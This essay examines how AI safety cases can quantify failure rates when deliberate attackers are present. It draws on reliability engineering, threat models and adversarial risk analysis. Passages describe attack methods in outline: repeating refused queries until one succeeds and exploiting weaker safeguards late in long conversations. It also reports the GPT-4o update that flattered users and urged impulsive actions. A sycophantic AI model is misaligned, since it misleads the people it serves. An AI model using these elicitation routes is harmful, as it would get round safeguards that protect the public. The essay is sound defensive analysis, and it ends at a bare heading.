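# Quantifying failure rates in AI safety cases that include adversarial attacks

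## Safety cases, failure rates and deliberate attacks

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear operators, railways, offshore oil companies and armed forces have long had to produce them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Since 2024, many people who work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have become interested in safety cases, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks.

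Safety engineers in older industries mostly dealt with worn parts and design mistakes. A public AI assistant also has users who deliberately try to make it fail. Engineers have usually quantified wear and design mistakes as far as they could, and relied on expert judgement for deliberate attacks. It is not settled how far attacks on AI models can be quantified.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case has three parts. The claim is the statement the writer wants others to accept. The evidence supports the claim, and may include test results or operating records. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines as a rule that links what people know or assume to the claim they are investigating.

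In *Security-Informed Safety*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) sketch a safety case for a small device such as a medical infusion pump. The top claim is that the pump, once in use, delivers its service acceptably. The argument splits this into a claim about the pump today and a claim about the pump in future. The claim about today is divided into claims that the staff have had the right training, that somebody has configured the pump correctly, and that the pump the hospital bought is sound. At the lowest level, the evidence comes from an evaluator's tests on a specimen rather than on the hospital's own pump, so the case also needs a claim that the supply chain delivers a pump equivalent to the one tested. Bloomfield and colleagues call this claim tricky to support when a digital product has undergone "small" changes.

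Safety cases for AI follow the same pattern. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One sub-claim is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, and another is that it poses no risk of novel ones. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks, with no argument in between. The missing argument matters because a model's failure at fifty hacking exercises supports a claim of "no risk" only if somebody explains why those exercises represent the attacks that matter.

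According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough, which is a claim about outcomes; showing that the developer followed a standard or used the best available tests is not sufficient. The case must also specify the conditions under which its argument holds, and attackers first appear in those conditions.

### Chance, flaws and attackers

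The international standard IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems, defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time through some form of degradation in the hardware. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, give this definition alongside that of a systematic failure, which is deterministically linked to a cause and can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the like. Software does not wear out, so "random" must be defined more broadly for AI. Here it describes a failure that arises in ordinary use without anyone trying to cause it, so that its frequency can be modelled as chance.

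Language models normally draw each next word at random from a probability distribution, so chance can affect whether they refuse a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured this effect by sending 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, while varying the random seed (the number that starts the random draw) and the temperature (which controls how random the draw is). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests were refused in some runs and partly or fully answered in others. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the model that judged the answers added some noise. The results also depended on the type of request, with requests for copyrighted text by far the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable. Because all the requests were openly harmful, the experiment shows that chance affects refusals but does not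 give a failure rate for ordinary users.

A systematic failure is built into the design or training and recurs whenever the triggering input occurs. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* reproduces a technical report's statement that a systematic failure happens with probability 1 once certain conditions are met. Those conditions can be as specific as a particular combination of inputs, an example given in the ILO Encyclopaedia.

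A clear example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025, which made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's early assessment that the change came from several alterations in training that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these alterations weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The company's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had produced good results, although some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The flaw reached everyone who received the update, and OpenAI dealt with it by restoring the earlier version, a remedy consistent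 with the definition in IEC 61508.

A deliberate attack is an attempt by an intelligent agent to make the system fail or to misuse it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, simulated attacks on Claude models by having another model write queries designed to extract instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They found that many queries have a small but non-zero elicitation probability, their term for the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model usually refuses can therefore still extract useful instructions if somebody sends it often enough. The simulated attackers did not learn from their failures, but a real attacker might.

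In an attack, therefore, somebody's choice of input causes the harmful answer. The attacker may well exploit the same chance variation or training flaw that causes failures for ordinary users, but the attacker searches for it deliberately.

### Rates, profiles and threat models

A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of time or use. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) separates failures per unit of time from failures per demand. The choice depends on how the part works. A pump motor that runs continuously can fail at any moment, so engineers count its failures per hour. A filter has to work when a dangerous answer reaches it, so the natural measure is its probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it lets through an answer it should block. Reliability engineers also use the probability that a system works correctly up to a given time, or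 the mean time between failures. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) lists both as definitions of reliability.

Each kind of rate is easy to convert into the other. If a filter checks 200 dangerous answers a day and misses 1 in 50, it fails four times a day on average. If the number of dangerous answers doubles, so do the daily failures, although the filter is no worse.

For that reason a failure rate depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system meets in ordinary use. Part of this distribution can be measured. The article *ChatGPT*, on the German news site heise online, reports OpenAI's estimate that about 0.01 percent of messages indicate a mental health problem such as psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test set of a thousand ordinary messages would probably contain no such messages, while a service with 10 million messages a day would receive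 about a thousand.

A profile that a developer estimates before release will never be exactly right. OpenAI acknowledged this in July 2026, after limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for long periods revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations had not captured. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They point out that even then a developer can miss failures, because deployment involves far more queries than the test.

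An operational profile describes what users ordinarily send. The corresponding description for attackers is a threat model, which states who they are, what they want, and what access and resources they have. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that safety cases often leave the system's environment implicit, and argue that this is inadequate once security matters. When they revise the case for their infusion pump, a step that had covered "benign" future events must also cover malicious ones, which changes a large part of the case. They also warn that attackers' abilities grow and security controls weaken over the life of the device.

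### The usual division of labour

Safety engineers commonly give random failures a numerical rate and treat deliberate attacks qualitatively. Systematic failures are harder to classify. A flaw has no inherent failure rate, but in ordinary use it causes failures at some rate because the inputs that trigger it occur with some frequency. For attacks, the engineer usually writes a threat model, lists the defences, and argues that they are sufficient against the attackers in the model. The conclusion covers only attackers within the stated limits and does not include an estimate of how often they appear.

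The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explicitly excludes sabotage from its safety goals for reactor accidents. In *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, a US court upheld the commission's refusal to consider sabotage risk because the risk assessment techniques of the time offered no meaningful basis for measuring it, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary.

The usual reason for the division is that nobody can estimate how often attackers will try or succeed. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, adds that past statistics are a poor guide, since discovering one new vulnerability can change the risk immediately, and that targeted attacks do not occur at random. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) makes the milder claim that likelihood is harder to estimate for threats. Some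 security analysts nevertheless assign likelihoods to attacks.

### An assistant with 10 million requests a day

A hypothetical AI assistant handles 10 million requests a day. The model is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate filter checks every answer and is meant to block any that would help someone cause serious harm. All the figures that follow are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

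Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 comes from somebody with an innocent question about dangerous chemistry, for instance which cleaning products not to mix. That makes 100 such requests a day. In 1 case out of 100 the model's random draw takes it too far and it writes out a usable recipe, and the filter misses 1 such recipe in 50. Then

100 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 0.02 harmful answers a day,

or about seven a year. Per request, the probability is 2 in a billion. This is a random failure with a proper rate, provided that the filter's misses have nothing to do with the model's lapses. If both tend to go wrong on the same requests, the multiplication is invalid and the true figure is higher.

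A flaw in training can cause this. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training may degrade. Suppose the hypothetical assistant has an extreme version of this weakness because its developers trained both the model and the filter almost entirely on short exchanges. Late in a very long conversation, the model always answers and the filter always lets the answer pass. If one of the 100 daily chemistry questions comes at such a point, the assistant gives one harmful answer every day, fifty times the rate from chance alone. Tests that use only short conversations would miss this.

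Now suppose an attacker wants the recipe and each request has the same odds as the innocent question, so it succeeds with probability 1/100 × 1/50, or 1 in 5,000. If the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^n. After 5,000 tries, that is about 63 percent, and 5,000 requests are only 0.05 percent of one day's traffic. An operator who watches for repeated requests might well stop this. But the attacker can also experiment until they find the weakness in long conversations, and after that nearly every attempt works. The rarity of such conversations in the operational profile doesn't help, because the attacker can start one at will.

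A harmful recipe that reaches the user may be word for word the same whether it came from chance, a flaw or an attack, so an engineer who sees only the recipe cannot tell which of them produced it.

### Attempts, successes and confidence

People who discuss the risk of attack often confuse three numbers: how often attackers try, how often an attempt succeeds, and how confident somebody is in a claim about the system. That claim may itself contain a probability.

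Guidance from NIST, the American standards institute, which Braband quotes, treats the first two separately. It combines the likelihood that somebody initiates a threat event with the likelihood that the event does damage. Suppose 40 people a year make a serious attempt on the hypothetical assistant, each with a 5 percent chance of success. The expected number of breaches is 40 × 0.05, or two a year. With 4,000 attempts at the same odds, it is 200. A test in which 5 percent of attacks succeed gives only the success probability for the attackers and methods in the test. Reporting it as "a 5 percent risk" leaves out the number of attempts. The success probability also depends on whether an "attempt" means a single message or a month of work, since a person whose messages each fail 99 times out of 100 may still succeed by the end of the month.

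Confidence in a claim is different from any probability stated in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain confidence with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20, the forecaster can be 95 percent confident in the next one. The 95 percent measures how reliable the forecasts are, and a forecast can itself include a probability. Similarly, a reviewer might be 80 percent confident that an attacker with an ordinary account and a week to try has at most a 5 percent chance of succeeding against the assistant. This does not mean that 80 percent of attacks fail. More testing could raise the reviewer's confidence to 95 percent without changing any attacker's chance of success.

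A developer can also trade the strength of a claim for confidence in it. Barrett and colleagues compare the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the weaker claim that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than some percentage. The weaker claim may be easier to believe. Even so, high confidence is hard to reach. In a fragment of a cyber misuse case with seven components, all of which had to hold, they needed 99.3 percent confidence in each component to reach 95 percent overall. Their calculation treats the components as independent, and several separate arguments for the same claim might give higher confidence. They still expect the difficulty to grow for a full safety case, which has far more than seven components.

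## Arguments over whether attacks have a rate

The expected number of breaches is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds, but risk analysts disagree about whether anyone can give those two factors meaningful values when an intelligent opponent influences both. Much of that argument was about terrorism and computer security, and took place years before developers began writing safety cases for AI models.

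### Chosen inputs and the worst case

Attackers choose their inputs, so the operational profile does not limit how often they can trigger a rare flaw. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) observe in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an accidental failure with a one-in-a-million chance may occur every time for an attacker who controls the conditions that lead to it.

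Qi and colleagues do not conclude that security has no probabilities. They make the weaker claim that estimating security failures from historical data is "less fruitful" than estimating accidents, because attackers keep changing their strategies and a system is only as strong as its weakest link. Security researchers therefore prefer to model the worst case. The difference shows in what a designer tries to minimise. Let θ stand for the design choices and L(θ, x) for the loss when the system receives input x. A designer concerned with accidents minimises the average loss over the operational profile D:

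min over θ of E[L(θ, x)], with x drawn from D.

A designer concerned with attacks minimises the largest loss that an attacker can cause with any input in the set A of available attacks:

min over θ of max L(θ, x), with x in A.

Developers have mostly taught language models to refuse by minimising an average over a collection of prohibited requests. They gather the requests from a red team (people or programs used to attack the system to test its defences) and train the model to answer fewer of them. But an attacker can write a request unlike any in the collection.

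Worst-case modelling can also miss differences in safety between designs. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 triggers a flaw in one version of the assistant, and 1 in a million in another. For ordinary users, the version with the rarer flaw is a thousand times safer. If A contains every possible input, the maximum loss is the same for both, even though an attacker would probably need much longer to find the rarer flaw. To distinguish the two versions by their worst cases, the analyst has to limit A with a threat model that includes how much time the attacker has. Qi and colleagues similarly warn that an organisation intent on strong defences may neglect cheap measures that reduce accidents but that a determined attacker can bypass.

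### Adaptation and past frequencies

Attackers respond to a repair, whereas replacing a worn seal in a pump does not make the other seals fail more often. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed measuring security numerically in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, but raised this difficulty themselves. An attacker gives up a line of attack once it looks exhausted, so those inputs become rarer. She also learns about the particular system and may invent attacks that neither she nor the owner had imagined, so inputs that once had no chance of occurring become likely. They concluded that security never has the fixed operational profile found in reliability work.

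They were unsure how much this matters. Nature also produces inputs that engineers could have anticipated but didn't, and the two cases look alike to the owner, who in both sees something he had not thought of. They suggested that an analyst might still be able to treat security probabilistically and need only be wary of the details.

Past attack frequencies can mislead even when attackers don't change their behavior. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) use a hypothetical record of about 2,100 attacks of two types. The defender sees only the totals, but the attackers know that some of them are elite and some ordinary.

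| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All together | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Elite and ordinary attackers both succeed more often with type B, but type A has four times the success rate in the totals because elite attackers mostly used it. A defender who saw only the totals and could strengthen only one defence would choose the one against A. If the attackers then shifted to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. The elite figure for B comes from only 11 attacks, so it is uncertain, but the ordinary attackers' results show the same pattern. An AI developer could make the same error by comparing two attack methods across all users without recording who tried which.

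A forecast based on past events can also score well and still miss the events that matter. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, a reply to a critic, Brown and Cox (2011) quote an evaluation of an American crisis early-warning system whose targets were 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. Naive models, built on earlier values of the event and a few facts such as population size, came close to both. But a model that uses only the earlier values will miss every start and end of a conflict. Forecasting next year's attacks on an AI model from last year's count has the same problem when a new group becomes interested in attacking it.

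### Estimates that attackers can read

Attackers who obtain the defender's risk analysis may use it to choose their attack, whereas a hazard map has no effect on earthquakes. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and carries out the one in the middle. The attacks that the experts thought most likely therefore have a probability of zero. In another of their examples, the attacker has little idea what will work and uses whichever attack the defender's analysis rates most likely to succeed. Random ratings would then predict the attack as accurately as the experts' ratings.

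Secrecy does not remove the difficulty, because an attacker can also do research. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who can carry out plan A, with a 30 percent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 percent chance. Both sides know these odds. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both targets lightly, which cuts them to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends putting the whole budget there. Suppose, however, that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns it will and uses it, and a 40 percent chance that he learns it won't and falls back on A. Heavy protection against B then saves

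0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives

on average, while light protection of both targets saves

0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

If the attacker can research both plans and prefers A when both would work, the probability of attack A is 0.3 and that of attack B is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Otherwise he stays at home. He attacks less often than he would without research, but every attack succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack is 0.72. That is the same as when he can research only B, and higher than the 0.6 he achieves with no research. Brown and Cox call this case the lowest risk for the defender because it is the only one in which an attack is less than certain, but their own figures suggest that it is not.

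The attacker's patience links the two factors in a similar way. Brown and Cox consider an attacker whose chance of success varies from day to day and who strikes only when it reaches some threshold. If the chance on any day is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 waits two days on average and succeeds 75 percent of the time. Against the same defence, an attacker with a threshold of 0.9 waits ten days on average and succeeds 95 percent of the time. "The probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs" therefore has no definite value until somebody specifies how the attacker decides to attack.

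Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who cannot know the attack probabilities list those consistent with what is known, instead of settling on one, and choose the defence whose worst expected loss over that list is smallest. In the example with two plans, the expected loss under light protection of both targets is never more than 144,000 lives, whatever research the attacker can do. Under heavy protection against B, it can reach 342,000.

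### Probability as a degree of belief

Several of these objections assume that a probability describes a long-run frequency in a stable process. Littlewood and colleagues prefer the Bayesian interpretation, in which a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something, given the information they have. A system's owner can then assign a 10 percent probability to a breach this year without assuming that attacks come from a stable process.

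On this interpretation, two people can give the same event different probabilities without either being mistaken, because they know different things. The owner may know the system thoroughly but not which attacks will come, while the attacker knows what she will try but not what effect it will have. Littlewood and colleagues add an imaginary all-knowing observer who sees every breach, including those that the owner or the attacker misses. If a security test shows that the owner was more optimistic than this observer, and the test resembled real use, the owner should assume that he is also too optimistic about the system in real use.

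Ezell and colleagues, whose work Brown and Cox were criticising, had defended probabilities of terrorist attack on similar grounds. They argued that all probabilities depend on what we currently know, and that those for terrorists are not fundamentally different from those for machinery. Ezell later objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples prove little about real analyses. Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that a single counterexample refutes a general claim. They are right about counterexamples, but a counterexample does not show how often the method goes wrong in practice.

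The Bayesian reply establishes that a probability of attack is meaningful, but not that it is accurate. Repeated tosses soon correct a mistaken belief about a coin, whereas almost nothing corrects a mistaken belief about a group that has never attacked before. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that expert probabilities for the actions of other nations, combatants and political leaders tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. That research concerned political events, so it is only indirect evidence about people who attack AI models.

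### Modelling the attacker's choice

An analyst can try to derive the probability of an attack from the attacker's situation instead of asking an expert for it. *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, by Rios Insua, Rios and Banks (2009), sets out a framework for this that combines statistical risk analysis with game theory. The analyst advises one side and works through the decision from the opponent's point of view. She is unsure of the opponent's aims, abilities and beliefs, so she puts a probability distribution on each. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, by Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), includes the opponent's style of strategic reasoning among the unknowns.

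Standard game theory usually assumes that both sides know each other's preferences and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, reject this as unrealistic for opponents who conceal such information. In their version, the probability that the attacker chooses action a is

P(a) = P(Ψ(a) ≥ Ψ(x) for every alternative x),

where Ψ(a) is the attacker's expected utility (how good he expects the result to be, on his own scale) if he chooses a. Ψ is a random quantity because the analyst does not know the attacker's utilities and beliefs. A computer draws a set of these from the analyst's distributions, works out the attacker's best action, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs in which a comes out best is the estimated probability of a.

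One of their examples concerns a government deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. A hijacking would succeed with probability 0.1 if marshals are aboard and 0.8 if they are not. The defender thinks there is an 80 percent chance of facing one class of terrorist and a 20 percent chance of facing another. In 10,000 simulated decisions the first class attempted a hijacking 84 percent of the time and the other class 39 percent, so the probability of an attempt is

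0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

With this figure, the defender's expected utility is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the decision may need only a rough estimate of the probability of an attempt. With the defender's utilities in the example, marshals are the better choice whenever that probability exceeds about 31 percent.

The terrorists' best choice depends on whether they expect marshals, so the defender must also model how they predict her decision. Their prediction depends on what they think she believes about them, and this chain could continue forever. Rios and Rios Insua end it when the defender has no more information to add, and at that point they use a distribution that favours no answer. If varying that distribution changes the recommendation, the defender needs more intelligence before relying on it.

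This approach deals with the objection that attackers react to defences, because the attack probability is an output of the model and changes with the defence. In another example from the same work, a defender has divided her resources equally between two sites, and the attacker does not know the split. She believes he overestimates what she has at Site 1. He will see any transfer she makes and draw conclusions from it. In the simulation, her best option is to move 15 percent of her total resources to Site 2, which the attacker then strikes with probability 0.94. Since 65 percent of her resources are now there, the attack has a 63 percent chance of failing, compared with 50 percent if she had moved nothing. If she moved the same amount the other way, he would strike Site 1 with probability 0.59.

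Brown and Cox do not oppose this kind of work, since they say that modelling what the attacker may learn is possible and important. They object to analysts who replace such modelling with a single judged probability. The remaining disagreement is over how far to trust the result. Critics can ask whether attackers maximise expected utility, though *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) allows for opponents who reason in other ways or act at random. A harder objection to answer is that the output is only as good as the analyst's distributions for the attacker's aims and beliefs.

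The framework also leaves open how many attackers exist. A government may have a short list of terrorist groups, but Rios and Rios Insua note that cybersecurity can involve a large and uncertain number of adversaries. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) has since extended the method to that field. A public AI assistant can also face a large and uncertain number of adversaries, since almost anybody can open an account.

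### Effort in place of time

Littlewood and colleagues started from reliability engineering, where the basic quantity is the time until the next failure. They argued that time seldom suits deliberate attacks, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They replaced it with the attacker's effort, which can include money, hours, skill and experience. Effort also covers activity that the system's running time doesn't measure. For example, an attacker may practise on a different system, or offer a bribe, which takes no time and whose chance of success depends on its size.

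Let E be the effort needed for the next breach. The security function

R(e) = P(E > e)

is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. If f is the probability density of E, the hazard rate

h(e) = f(e) / R(e)

measures the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort, given that everything so far has failed.

To find how often breaches occur in a year, an analyst needs two things: breaches as a function of effort, and effort as a function of time. For an expected number the combination is simple. If attackers make N attempts a year, and g(e) describes how the attempts are distributed over levels of effort, then

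expected breaches per year = N × ∫ (1 − R(e)) g(e) de.

R describes how well the system resists, while N and g describe the people who attack it.

Littlewood and colleagues considered only R, partly because the pattern of effort over time is hard to discover and varies greatly with the application and its surroundings, but mainly because security conditional on effort seemed to them a "more natural" attribute of a system than an average over all the efforts attackers might make. They had made a similar point about a nuclear reactor's protection system, for which engineers may state reliability per demand. They wrote that it would be unreasonable to let the frequency of demands affect the judgement of the protection system itself.

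The environment still has some influence on a measure based on attacker effort, because some legitimate uses may leave a system more exposed than others to the same effort. The claim therefore still has to specify the conditions of use.

They also did not know what shape R takes. If the hazard rate is constant, the attacker's past failures make no difference to her future chances. But a sensible attacker tries her best ideas first, so the hazard rate falls as she works through them. Learning from failures makes it rise, as when someone guessing a password from a list of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance at the first guess and a 1 in 100 chance after 900 failures. She could even sell the list of failed guesses to another attacker. The two tendencies might cancel out. R may also never fall to zero, in which case even unlimited effort might fail.

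If several attackers work independently and the hazard rate is a constant λ, the probability of no breach is exp(−λ × total effort), so a hundred people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends a hundred hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable. They described their whole proposal as tentative and thought it should begin with modestly secure systems, because only those are breached often enough to study.

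### Twenty attempts a year

Suppose that people make 20 serious attempts a year to extract a dangerous recipe from the hypothetical assistant, where an attempt means everything one person does before succeeding or giving up. Of these, 90 percent are low-effort and succeed with probability 0.001. The other 10 percent are high-effort and succeed with probability 0.1. The expected number of breaches is

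18 × 0.001 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.018 + 0.2 = 0.218 a year.

The two high-effort attempts account for more than nine-tenths of the total.

Now suppose that the expected number of attempts is unknown and could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 200. With an equally strong assistant and the same mix of attackers, the breach rate ranges from 0.0218 to 2.18 a year. If breaches occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is between 2 percent and 89 percent.

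The developer can test the success probabilities. It could give skilled testers the same access and time as the assumed high-effort attackers and count how many get the recipe. If the true chance is 0.1, about 3 out of 30 attempts should succeed. Measuring the 0.001 probability for low-effort attackers would take thousands of attempts, but an error there matters less because doubling that probability adds only 0.018 breaches a year. Some existing experiments measure attackers' effort in this way.

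No such test can show whether 2 people or 200 will try next year. Records of blocked accounts cover only past attempts that the operator noticed. The mix of attackers is equally hard to test. If 4 of the 20 attempts are high-effort, the expected number of breaches rises to 0.416.

The example also implicitly assumes that one attacker's effort does not help another. Suppose a low-effort attempt takes one hour and a high-effort attempt takes 100. The two success probabilities then roughly match a constant hazard rate of 0.001 per hour, and multiplying that rate by the total of 218 hours gives the 0.218 breaches. But if someone publishes a successful method halfway through the year, and it gives each of the nine remaining low-effort attackers an even chance of success, they can expect 4.5 breaches between them. Littlewood and colleagues anticipated such clusters of breaches, so they defined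 the effort to the next breach as the effort to the first breach that exploits a particular vulnerability.

### Which factor each objection affects

Attackers choose their inputs after deciding to attack, so that choice does not affect the attempt rate. But it means testers cannot estimate the success probability by feeding the system ordinary inputs and counting the failures. If testers instead choose inputs as attackers would, their success rate already includes the effect of that choice.

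Adaptation affects both factors. Attackers turn to easier targets when a defence improves, which changes the number of attempts, and they develop new methods, which changes the chance that an attempt succeeds. Developers can repeat a test when new methods appear, so the main problem for the success probability is that each estimate goes out of date. A statement that high-effort attackers succeed 10 percent of the time should include the test date and the methods the testers knew.

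The unreliability of past frequencies matters most for the attempt rate, because past attempts are nearly the only direct evidence of it. Success rates taken from incident records are also unreliable, as the example of elite and ordinary attackers shows, but a test can avoid that error by fixing the attacker's skill and reporting a separate success rate for each skill level.

Publishing an estimate mainly changes where attackers direct their attempts, and testing the system cannot show where those attempts will go. The estimated success probability is also unreliable, because attackers who wait for a good opportunity, like Brown and Cox's patient attacker, succeed more often than those who attack on a date set by the tester. A developer can reduce this problem by testing the weakest conditions an attacker could wait for, such as the days after a new model release, and by counting waiting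 time as part of the attacker's effort.

Given these objections, the attempt rate is a subjective estimate, which analysts can constrain with a model of the attacker but can seldom check. They can still estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, provided they specify the attacker, level of effort and date.

Verendel (2009), in *Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis*, surveyed 90 papers on measuring security from 1981 to 2008 and sorted them by what they tried to quantify, what they assumed and how they validated their results. He found that researchers had seldom validated their methods by comparing them with one another or with data from systems in operation. Many had also borrowed assumptions from fields such as reliability theory and economics without evidence that these hold for security. Littlewood and colleagues had listed several such assumptions as open questions in 1993,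 including a constant hazard rate and independence between attackers.

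## Statistical testing of random failures

Reliability theory suits random failures better than failures caused by attackers. A tester can run a system on ordinary inputs, count how often it fails, and calculate an upper limit on its failure probability. Engineers have made such calculations for reactor protection software, aircraft controls and self-driving cars, and the same mathematics applies to an AI assistant.

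### How a flaw can have a rate

In ordinary use, a flaw causes failures at some rate because the inputs that trigger it arrive by chance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses this randomness to model software failures, although it acknowledges that a program on its own is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. *Evaluation of Software Dependability* (Littlewood, 1996) identifies a second source of uncertainty, since nobody knows beforehand which inputs the program will handle incorrectly.

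Let D(x) be the share of ordinary requests that take the form x (the operational profile), and f(x) the probability that the system fails when it receives x. The failure probability per request is then

p = Σ D(x) × f(x), summed over all possible requests x.

For a conventional program, f(x) is either 0 or 1, but for a language model that samples its words at random, f(x) can take any value from 0 to 1. An assistant that always fails on one request in a million has the same p as an assistant that has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every request, and ordinary users would see about the same number of failures from both.

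Existing safety standards set no numerical targets for software, because its failures are systematic. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine-learned components should have such targets. The standards do set a target for a whole safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, and software flaws contribute to that function's failures even if they aren't counted. Flaws are also especially likely to remain in a trained component, and testers have good methods for estimating how often inputs trigger them.

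### The bound from failure-free tests

Suppose a tester draws n requests independently from the operational profile and the system handles all of them correctly. If its failure probability is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true probability is below p, the tester needs enough requests that a system with failure probability p would pass them all at most 5 percent of the time:

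(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. For p = 0.0001, the full formula gives 29,956 tests.

According to Littlewood, the main protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station originally had a target of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. People doubted that anybody could demonstrate this, and a new analysis of the reactor's safety case found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. That reduces the number of failure-free tests the formula requires to 2,995.

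If one test fails, the total number of tests needed to support the claim of 1 in 10,000 rises to about 47,400. The tester cannot ignore the failure after repairing the flaw, because the repair may introduce a new one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the repair.

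Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what 95 percent confidence means: if the failure rate were above the bound, a test run without failures would have had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring. It does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the tester has to start with a probability for each possible rate, as in Bayesian inference.

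The hypothetical assistant handles 10 million requests a day, so 29,956 clean tests give little reassurance: they are compatible with almost 1,000 harmful answers a day. To show that the failure probability is below one in a million, the developer would need 3 million tests, equal to about seven hours of traffic. To confirm the earlier estimate of 2 in a billion, the developer would need 1.5 billion tests, equal to 150 days of traffic.

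Somebody also has to judge the answers. At a minute each, 3 million answers take 50,000 hours. The developer could use another model as the judge, but a judge that misses some harmful answers would undercount failures. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier paper and described a similar shift in conventional software. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so more of the remaining doubt was about the test equipment and the method of deciding whether each output was right.

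Testing the model and the filter separately and multiplying their failure probabilities would save effort, but it is valid only if the two fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain why they may not, even when separate teams build them. Some inputs are harder than others, and if one part fails on an input, the input is probably hard for the other too. Suppose 10 percent of dangerous requests are hard, and that on these the model and the filter each fail 1 time in 10, independently. Neither fails on the rest. Each part then fails on 1 percent of dangerous requests, and multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The actual rate is 10 percent × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000.

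### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

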